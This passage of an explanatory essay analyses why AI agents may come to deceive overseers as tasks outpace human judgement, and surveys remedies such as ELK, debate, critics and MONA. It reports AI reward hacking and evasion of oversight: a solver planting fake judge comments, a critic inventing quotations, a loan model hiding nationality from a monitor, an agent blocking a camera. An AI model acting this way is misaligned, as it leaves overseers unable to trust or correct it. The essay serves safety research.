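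If an agent solves half of its tasks (*s* = 0.5) and its overseer catches 90% of polished failures (*q* = 0.9), honest work wins approval 50% of the time and influencing the overseer wins it 10% of the time, so honest work leads by 40 points. If the agent improves while the tasks stay the same, *s* might rise to 0.95. The agent's failures may also become more convincing, but even if *q* falls to 0.6, honest work leads by 55 points.

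The result changes if the tasks get harder as the agent gets better. Developers have a reason to choose tasks this way, because RL learns little from a task on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Users also tend to hand over harder work once an agent has proved itself on easier work. The agent's success rate then stays near one half while the tasks move further beyond what the overseer can judge. The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

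| Stage | Honest work succeeds (*s*) | Overseer catches polished failures (*q*) | Influence succeeds (1 − *q*) | Share of approved work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 29% |
| Late | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 41% |

Influence overtakes honest work when *q* drops below 0.5. At the late stage, the agent is much more capable and no less honest by nature. Wang and Huang also conjecture a threshold at which a stronger agent turns to manipulation, but here the cause is the choice of tasks.

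The last column assumes that the agent tries every task and polishes its failures, so it wins approval with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). One more percentage point of skill at the task raises this probability by *q* points, while one more point of skill at getting failures past the overseer raises it by 1 − *s* points. At the early stage, the gain is 0.9 points from task skill and 0.5 from polish. At the late stage, the gain from task skill falls to 0.3 points, while the gain from polish is still 0.5. If both skills are equally easy to learn, the same inequality therefore determines which one training rewards more.

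The reward for admitting failure has to exceed 0.1 at the early stage and 0.7 at the late stage to make admitting failure a better choice for the agent than submitting a polished failure. But an agent that gets 0.7 for admitting failure gains only 0.15 by making a serious attempt first, so it may not try.

All of this depends on *q* falling as tasks get harder. There are several arguments that it will.

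### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

The researcher Paul Christiano has written about the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, a 2016 wiki page by jessicat, sets it out formally. An overseer wants the agent to produce an output *y* with a high true value *U*(*y*), but can only reward it based on an estimate, *B*(*y*). Maximising the estimate also maximises the true value as long as the agent can't predict where the estimate is wrong. If it can, it will earn more reward by aiming for the overseer's mistakes.

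An overseer can be unable to judge an agent's output even when the overseer is more intelligent, because the agent may have had thoughts while producing the output that the overseer never had. Suppose the agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that it fits some solution of the whole puzzle. The agent solves the puzzle and copies out a few squares. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if it has many solutions, most of those the overseer finds won't match the agent's squares, even if the squares are correct.

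Another example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The overseer wants a string that the function produces from an input beginning with 111. The agent can easily make one by running the function on such an input. An overseer who sees only the result cannot tell it from a random string.

An unsigned commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same page, points out that both of these have a simple remedy, which is for the agent to justify its answer by showing the full grid or the original input. The remedy fails when the overseer wants something to be absent, as when it asks for a picture of a cat with no hidden message. There is no short proof that a picture is clean, and although there is a short proof that a picture contains a message, it is held by the agent that hid the message. The commenter restates the problem as how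 to get the arguments *against* an answer from an agent that benefits from withholding them.

The distinction helps predict where *q* will fall. Asking for evidence should keep *q* high when good work comes with a short proof. Asking will help much less when the overseer needs to know that a program has no back door or that a plan has no hidden drawback, since an honest agent has little more to show than a dishonest one.

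jessicat also considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts, and objects that this requires understanding how the agent's mind works. Models that reason in words have since made this easier, provided that the words reflect the thinking that produced the answer.

### Playing to the best available judge

Ajeya Cotra makes a broader case about training in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that uses human feedback to train a very capable model, Alex, on many kinds of tasks. Training rewards whatever the evaluators approve, so where they hold a false belief or have a bias, Alex gets more reward by conforming to it than by being accurate.

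Magma could try to keep Alex honest by using better-informed evaluators. In Cotra's caricature, Alex talks to third graders while sixth graders judge its honesty, then to sixth graders while ninth graders judge, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always watching, and that honesty is the safe choice. But Magma will run out of better evaluators, and a model that understands its situation will know this. Alex can get the most reward by acting as if the best evaluators Magma could plausibly employ were judging every answer. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and let only its brightest scholars reward it, complete honesty would still not have earned the most reward.

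Using many different evaluators has a similar limit. Some of their errors may cancel out, and Alex may behave better when it doesn't know who will judge it. But Alex can look for clues about the evaluator, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone.

The argument shows that *q* stays below 1, which is weaker than showing that *q* falls and doesn't by itself make influence the better route. If an overseer catches 95% of polished failures, honest work is still better on any task that the agent can do more than 5% of the time. The ladder of evaluators should also keep *q* high for every task that the people at the top understand. Influence becomes the better route only on tasks too hard for those people, or on subjects where they share a mistake.

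Cotra also assumes that Alex learns to pursue reward, rather than just picking up habits that earned it. When Cotra wrote, this was hard to test because models lacked the creativity and awareness that the argument requires. Experiments now provide more direct evidence. For example, the ExploitGym agents reasoned at length about their grader, but there is still little evidence that RL generally makes models optimize for the grader.

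Cotra thought Alex would exploit human biases more often than it would edit its own scores, because security holes might be rare and people would punish such an obvious violation if they discovered it. The ExploitGym agents did attack the system itself, but they expected a program, not a person, to judge them.

### Predicting what a person will believe

An agent often has information about whether its work is good. If the overseer could ask and get a truthful answer, *q* would stay high on tasks that no human could judge unaided. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to give such answers and explain why the obvious method might fail.

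"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building in which an AI protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put something in front of the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent these events, because otherwise it couldn't forecast what the camera will show.

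The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will stay honest on harder ones. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
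- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can see what happened. When the tampering is too good for a person to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe. An AI that chooses actions based on the human simulator's reports is again rewarded for fooling the camera.

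Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. Suppose people get 100 of 10,000 training questions wrong. A perfect simulator matches all 10,000 answers, while a perfect translator disagrees with the 100 wrong ones, and training penalises it each time. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside to ask what happens when the answers are all correct. But the programmers approved about half of the wrong assertions, which suggests that real training data could contain many such mistakes.

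With flawless answers, both reporters score equally well, so the result may depend on which one is simpler for training to find. Simulating a person takes a fixed amount of machinery, however sophisticated the predictor is. Translation may get harder as the predictor grows and represents the world in less familiar ways. If it represents the world as atoms, the translator has to work out which arrangements count as a diamond. Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 100, and the translator has a complexity of 1 for every 1,000 parts of the predictor. Translation is simpler until the predictor reaches 100,000 parts, after which simulation is simpler. In the cost comparison, *c*ₜ rises with the AI's ability while *c*ₘ stays the same.

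#### Making the simulator work harder

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time. A simulator has to work through everything a person would infer from the video, while an honest translator may be able to look up the answer because the predictor has already worked out what happened. The translator's speed advantage might grow with larger predictors. It disappears if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer quickly, but they couldn't rule out a clever set of questions on which the honest translator stays faster.

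A related idea is to favour reporters that rely on what the predictor computes early, before it has computed the final video. The translator should need less of the predictor's computation because it doesn't need the video. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and decides later whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then compute what the human will believe before it computes whether the diamond is stolen, so a reporter can answer earlier by reporting that belief.

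Developers could also reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, which a simulator mostly ignores. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without giving any more information about the diamond. The reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible.

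The human simulator is not necessarily the likely outcome. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable case in which a training method fails, and reject the method if they find one. They also acknowledge that researchers had not thoroughly explored even some of the simplest methods. Their argument is a reason not to assume that an AI will report what it knows, especially if people give wrong answers in its training data.

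### When checking is easier than doing

The most common reply is that an overseer doesn't need to be able to do a task to check it. A completed Sudoku takes seconds to verify. The reply is strongest in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof no matter how hard it was to find.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The diameter of such a shape is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another. Hirsch asked whether a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions always has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only 5% over the limit. Mathematicians then asked whether the diameter is always at most some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*. The AI disproof shows that no polynomial works.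 *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) places the disproof among major AI-driven results across mathematics.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the result without having looked at the proof, because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. Huiberts cites an AI model's estimate that the smallest shape in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, which is too many for anyone to examine it directly. Experts had also disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, so their intuition would have been a poor check.

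Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An agent can't pass such a check by writing confidently or skipping a difficult step. For the proof itself, *q* is close to 1 however hard the task is, so polish doesn't become more useful as tasks get harder.

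#### Checking the statement

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but someone still has to check that this is the statement people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting all three numbers to zero gives a counterexample.

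Formalizing a theorem as a false statement by mistake is fairly harmless, since no proof of it will pass. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous. If the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, although Fermat proved that case himself. An agent that is rewarded for passing Lean and can write its own statement could earn the reward by choosing an easier theorem.

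An expert can usually spot such a problem in a short statement, but advanced mathematics may need thousands of lines of definitions that the standard library doesn't yet contain. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond that library. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, but in November 2026 Xena's writer had met no one who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it.

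Even an obvious mismatch can also mislead people who don't check for it. Of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, so this was not deception. But a grader that checked only whether some Lean code compiled would have passed all of these results.

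With formal checking, the overseer has to check the statement rather than the proof. This saves a lot of work when a short statement has a long proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean. It saves less work for most software, because a full description of what a program should and should not do can be nearly as complicated as the program.

### When results come late or people disagree

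No tool can check a research paper, a business strategy or a proposed law the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. In the first results from their tests of open-ended work, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents.

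The reviewers recognised bad work, which is reassuring about *q* but less so about the comparison with *s*. If an agent's honest research has a 5% chance of being good enough, influencing reviewers has a higher expected reward unless they catch over 95% of polished failures. Training on reviewers' verdicts might also improve the papers, or it might only make them harder to reject.

Weak oversight may partly cause the chasm. RL improves an agent's work only as far as the reward tracks quality, so agents should progress fastest where checking is easy and reliable. They would then have learned least about doing the work properly on the tasks where overseers are easiest to mislead.

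Cotra considers making Alex justify its actions with arguments or demonstrations, and expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or an experiment is often decisive. It should work less well in policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology, where rigorous studies can support several conclusions depending on the reader's prior beliefs. Finding the most persuasive argument probably leads to the right answer more often than chance, but an agent rewarded for persuasiveness will also find whatever arguments people overrate.

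#### Waiting for the outcome

Even if nobody can judge a piece of work when the agent hands it in, its results may expose a failure later. A bridge falls down, a drug doesn't work, or a forecast turns out to be wrong. Suppose results reveal a share *e* of the polished failures that the overseer missed, and the agent then loses its reward. The chance of catching a failure becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*e*

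At the late stage of the earlier example, *q* is 0.3 and honest work succeeds half the time. If results reveal half of the missed failures, the total chance of catching a failure rises to 0.65, and honest work is again the better strategy. Revealing anything above 29% of the missed failures would be enough.

Judging work by its outcome is realistic for some kinds of work. Software runs thousands of times soon after its release, so common faults appear quickly. But a back door that waits for a rare input may stay hidden for years. Economic policy is even harder to judge, because a country tries only one policy at a time and economists keep arguing about what the alternative would have done. An agent that expects such an argument has little reason to think a bad outcome will be held against it.

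Delay also makes the results hard to use in training. A training run that lasts weeks can't use a reward that arrives five years later, and Cotra doubts that a later penalty would necessarily undo a tendency that earlier rewards had strengthened. Developers could train on past cases with known outcomes, but they would have to make sure the agent hadn't already been exposed to those outcomes.

The agent may also influence how people see the outcome. In the SmartVault, the overseer relies on the camera to check that the plan worked, but the plan involves tampering with that camera. If a thief leaves a fake screen that rips a week later, the overseer can discover the theft, but a more careful thief would leave nothing to find. The more capable the agent, the less an overseer can count on discovering the failure later. Some failures also do irreversible damage, so discovering them afterwards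 is a poor substitute for catching them in time.

### Overseers with AI help

An AI assistant can also make the overseer more capable by searching for errors, explaining difficult steps and running more tests than a person would have time for. Researchers call the study of such methods scalable oversight, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as developing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

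Early evidence was encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. The people did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without help. They evidently caught some of its errors while using its knowledge. However, the model's task was to answer the questions, and nobody had trained it to win people's approval for wrong answers.

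An assistant helps the overseer only if it can find out what the agent knows and pass it on. Christiano and colleagues argue that this might take far more computing than training the agent did. Training adjusts a neural network until its predictions fit the data, and the network's knowledge doesn't have to be in a form people can understand. A model that predicts how a protein folds may be much easier to train than one that can also explain why it folds that way. The overseer and the assistant could then do everything right and still understand less than the agent. A developer under pressure to save money might also skip the explanations.

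This objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. An assistant that reviews code can look for the same flaws as the agent that wrote it, and can show the overseer an input that makes the program fail. The overseer doesn't need to understand how the assistant found that input. When the flaw is a questionable assumption in an economic forecast, the assistant can only offer another argument, and the overseer has to decide which AI to believe.

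### Measuring oversight across an ability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes when one AI is more capable than the other. In each of their four games, a player called Houdini tries to defeat oversight and a player called the Guard tries to prevent it. They had language models play both roles against one another, and used the results to give each model an Elo score in each role, on the scale that chess players use:

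P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*g)/400))

Here *E*ₕ is Houdini's score and *E*g is the Guard's. When the scores are equal, each side wins half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, rise in a straight line after that, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. A counting game with a known best strategy showed this pattern. In the oversight games, the slope of the line shows how much each side gains from being more capable in general. The last column gives the Guard's estimated chance of success against a Houdini that is 400 points ahead in general ability:

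| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify a secret killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that Houdini put in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a role-played AI from escaping its company | Guard | 9.4% |

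The success rate for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge could get 50% by tossing a coin, while random play almost never wins the other games. If these success rates were values of *q*, influence would have about a 90% chance of success in three of the games, far more than honest work would have at the edge of an agent's ability.

They aren't quite values of *q*, as the most relevant game, Backdoor Code, shows. Houdini has to write a flaw that passes the program's ordinary tests, produces a wrong output on an input of its choice, and escapes the Guard's notice. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their flaws worked. Among flaws that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard, so in this game a more capable agent didn't lower *q*. The flaws were simple enough that a person would often have noticed them, and a harder version might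 give a different result.

The slopes are more encouraging than the totals. In three of the four games, a Guard gained more from extra ability than a Houdini did, so oversight would get easier if both sides improved at the same rate. The danger comes from an ability gap that stays open or widens, which is likely if a person without AI help oversees an agent that is replaced by a better model every few months.

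#### Overseeing in steps

A developer could try to cross a large gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of stages for each game.

Suppose both sides gain one point of skill at the game for each point of general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. In a single stage, the Guard wins 9% of the time against a Houdini with 800 more points of general ability. If that gap is split into four stages of 200 points each, the Guard wins each stage 76% of the time and all four 33% of the time. That is a large improvement, but oversight would still fail about two times in three, which is far too often for a dangerous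 system.

Adding stages lowers the Guard's chance of winning if it has no initial lead. Its chance is then 1% with one stage and about 0.3% with four, because it must win every stage and is more likely to lose than win each one. Engels and colleagues prove that one stage is best when the two sides would have even odds at equal ability. A chain of overseers therefore works only on tasks where detecting bad work is already easier than hiding it.

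The calculation treats each stage as independent, but an overseer that missed a flaw in one model might pass the same blind spot on to the next. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive rather than training them in a way that rewarded deception, and pretending to escape in a wargame is easier than actually escaping. The models they tested are now old, and the success rates come from extending the fitted lines without allowing for either side's performance to level off.

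The scale is harder to interpret at the top end because Chatbot Arena relies on people's preferences. Engels and colleagues suspect that some of the ratings reflect how well a model suits human tastes. When people can't judge the work, a 400-point lead could mean that a model is much more capable or that it is much better at appearing capable.

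## Ways to make honest work the better-paid route

An overseer who is less capable than the agent can still change how much the agent gains from each route. In the cost comparison, influence is worth *p*ₘ·*V* − *c*ₘ − *d*·*L*. Developers can make influence less likely to succeed, stop the agent from gaining by it, reward the alternatives more, or raise the expected penalty.

### Critics that help the judge

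Most proposals target *p*ₘ by helping the judge find flaws in the work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write comments on code. They used RLHF, so the critic earned reward when contractors liked its critiques, and it could have learned to sound perceptive instead of being right. To guard against this, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one, so that raters could check whether a critique had found it.

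CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years of Python experience, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more false ones. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

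Invented bugs matter because an honest agent needs the judge to approve correct work as well as reject incorrect work. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions approved 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 23 points. Suppose a critic led them to reject half of the incorrect assertions they would otherwise have approved, and a tenth of the correct ones. The gap would grow to 41 points. If the critic's false alarms led them to reject half of those correct ones instead of a tenth, the gap would shrink to less than 12 points.

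The judge's accuracy also depends on what the assistant shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in sentences written by Gemini. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people working alone judged 69.3% correctly, and people who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations judged 73.3% correctly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit. People did better when the verdict was right but worse than unaided when it was wrong.

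A judge who defers to an assistant repeats its mistakes, and an agent that can predict those mistakes can exploit them. Showing raters quotations as evidence stopped helping once they had practised. By then, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the full report with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate.

### Debate

If a critic is rewarded for pleasing a judge, its criticism also needs checking. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using another AI to do this. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, a person or a weaker model decides which to believe, and the winner gets the reward. An agent that submits failed work that looks good then faces an opponent of similar ability that is rewarded for exposing it. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

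*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One debater, the coder, writes the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer picks out one step, a call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library, and the judge only has to look up which version it runs.

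Such a debate follows a single path through an argument that may be too long to read. If every claim rests on two smaller claims, an argument with a million basic steps has only about 20 levels, so about 20 exchanges lead to a step the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that this method lets a judge with limited computing power settle problems far beyond its own ability. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real ones don't have.

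#### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics questions with people as debaters and judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might use a vague phrase and settle its meaning later, so they proposed letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know where the argument went next. But a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and they had no remedy for them.

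Their simplified illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number has smaller prime factors, and proves that the test is valid. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can reply to the honest proof in the same way, by saying that one of its steps must be wrong but that they don't know which.

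Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single wrong one ruins it. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has only a 2% chance of finding the error. If at least 100 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, the same 20 checks would expose a false argument about 88% of the time. Random checking therefore works only for arguments that can survive a few mistakes.

The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the error is. In a strategy Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. This takes little effort, but refuting the result may mean searching the entire argument. Debate depends on the opposite assumption, that a false argument is harder to make than to refute.

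Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a protocol that changes who has to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits the answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find anything wrong with the probabilities, the estimator wins, so a prover who hides an error too well for anyone to locate loses.

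This makes it harder for an honest prover to win. Suppose an answer holds only if 100 independent claims are all true, and the estimator assigns each a probability of 99%. Each estimate is nearly right, so the prover gains almost nothing by contesting one, but together they imply only a 37% chance that the answer holds. The proof that an honest prover can win therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An answer that needed any 90 of the 100 claims to be true would easily meet this requirement.

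Even without stability, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computing power as its opponent. The protocol lowers *p*ₘ everywhere, but it also lowers the chance of approval for correct answers supported only by fragile arguments. The theorem applies to players who have found their best strategies, and training may not produce such players. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main result.

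#### How well judges do

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an encouraging early result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debaters could read a science-fiction story, and judges had to answer a question about it without seeing the text. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of two possible answers, and that answer was wrong half the time.

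| Judges | Accuracy with no help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but a more persuasive adviser with no opponent made the judges less accurate. Claude likewise had no opponent when persuading quiz takers, and its skill helped it more when it argued for wrong answers than for right ones.

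Honest debaters had an unusual advantage in debates about the stories. A program marked which quotations really came from the text, so they could produce proof that dishonest debaters couldn't fake. Judges who can already see everything have less to gain from such proof.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five experiments and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose more, from 45.8% to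 65.3%.

Despite these gains, the side defending the falsehood still persuaded 42% of individual judges, compared with 12% of the human judges in the story experiment. Weaker AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a plausible explanation for some of this variation. They gave a stronger model programming problems and visual puzzles, let a critic agree or disagree with its answer, and asked a weaker model for a verdict. For three of the five pairs of models, the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right answers. Debate had no clear effect for the other two pairs.

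The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticism. In the two pairs without a benefit, judges did much less checking of their own after reading a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the need for a critic that is better than the judge would also explain why Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers gained nothing from seeing two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts. The AI was less accurate than the fact-checkers on those sentences.

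Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all of the benefit of debate, and that further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. If this holds in other settings, a developer could get most of that benefit from a single extra message.

#### Training models to win debates

None of those experiments used RL to make the debaters better at winning, which is when an agent would have the most opportunity to learn how to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used RL this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the effects of training.

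When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to deceive it by inserting remarks that looked like the judge's own comments. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% in a run that used the correct answers as the reward. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two runs. More usefully, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't need to guess when to stop training.

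In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. During RL, the solver soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving them was the easier way to win. Without a critic, the solver later learned to hack the judge.

The critic also has an incentive to mislead the judge, because if the solver is right three-quarters of the time, truthful criticism can win at most a quarter of the debates. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, though it did not help in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

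Kenton and colleagues think that a model trained through debate will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict the players. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Maths is also a favourable subject because every answer is either right or wrong. Debate looks useful for lowering *p*ₘ, but someone has to keep the contest balanced as both players improve.

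### Agents that gain nothing by changing the reward

An agent has no use for a successful manipulation if its plans give no credit for the result. Everitt and colleagues apply this to agents that can rewrite their own reward function. An ordinary RL agent compares plans by the reward it expects to receive, including any reward that a rewritten function would give it. Their alternative judges every plan by the function in force *now*:

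ordinary value of a plan = sum of *R*(state at step *k*; settings at step *k*)

alternative value of a plan = sum of *R*(state at step *k*; current settings)

In the toy world of rocks and diamonds, suppose the current settings are the intended ones, which give 1 point for a diamond in the goal area and subtract 1 for a rock. The agent could deliver one diamond and score 1 point per step. Or it could first switch the rock setting to +1, then deliver a diamond and a rock, and score 2. An ordinary agent tampers with the setting. The alternative agent scores that plan by the current settings and gets 1 − 1 = 0, so it just delivers the diamond.

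The agent needs a way to calculate the reward for situations it has only imagined, and an assumption about its own later behaviour. An agent that expects a new reward function to change its later choices has a reason to protect the current one, even from users who want to correct it. An agent that plans as if it would always follow the current function won't resist correction, but won't prepare for it either. Everitt and colleagues imagine such an agent starting an unstoppable diamond factory even though it could predict that its user wants only a million diamonds.

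The method removes the reward for only one kind of tampering. If the current function is flawed, the agent will still exploit the flaw, and it may feed the function false information. The method applies to agents that plan with an explicit reward function, but the RL that developers use on language models reinforces whatever earned a high recorded score, so a model that had altered the record would learn to do it again.

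#### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Many cheats need preparation. An agent writes an easy test and later passes it, or blocks a camera and later does something the camera would have shown. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the reward for preparing. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary RL, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. Under MONA, it gets credit only for the immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

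MONA reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step

Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. An overseer gives a reward of 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.7 for trivial ones. The code would score 0.6 on the thorough tests and 0.95 on the trivial ones. Ordinary RL adds the rewards from both stages, so trivial tests earn a total of 1.65 and thorough tests earn 1.4. MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.7 when it trains the first stage, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer.

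Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary RL in three settings, and in the two that used language models they gave both methods exactly the same feedback:

- **Writing tests and code.** Ordinary RL produced tests that were correct but too simple. The model scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. MONA scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the hidden tests.
- **Deciding on loans.** A model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary RL, the model passed the nationality on through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for some applicants, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without that information.
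- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this. Ordinary RL learned to block the camera with one box and score with both. MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

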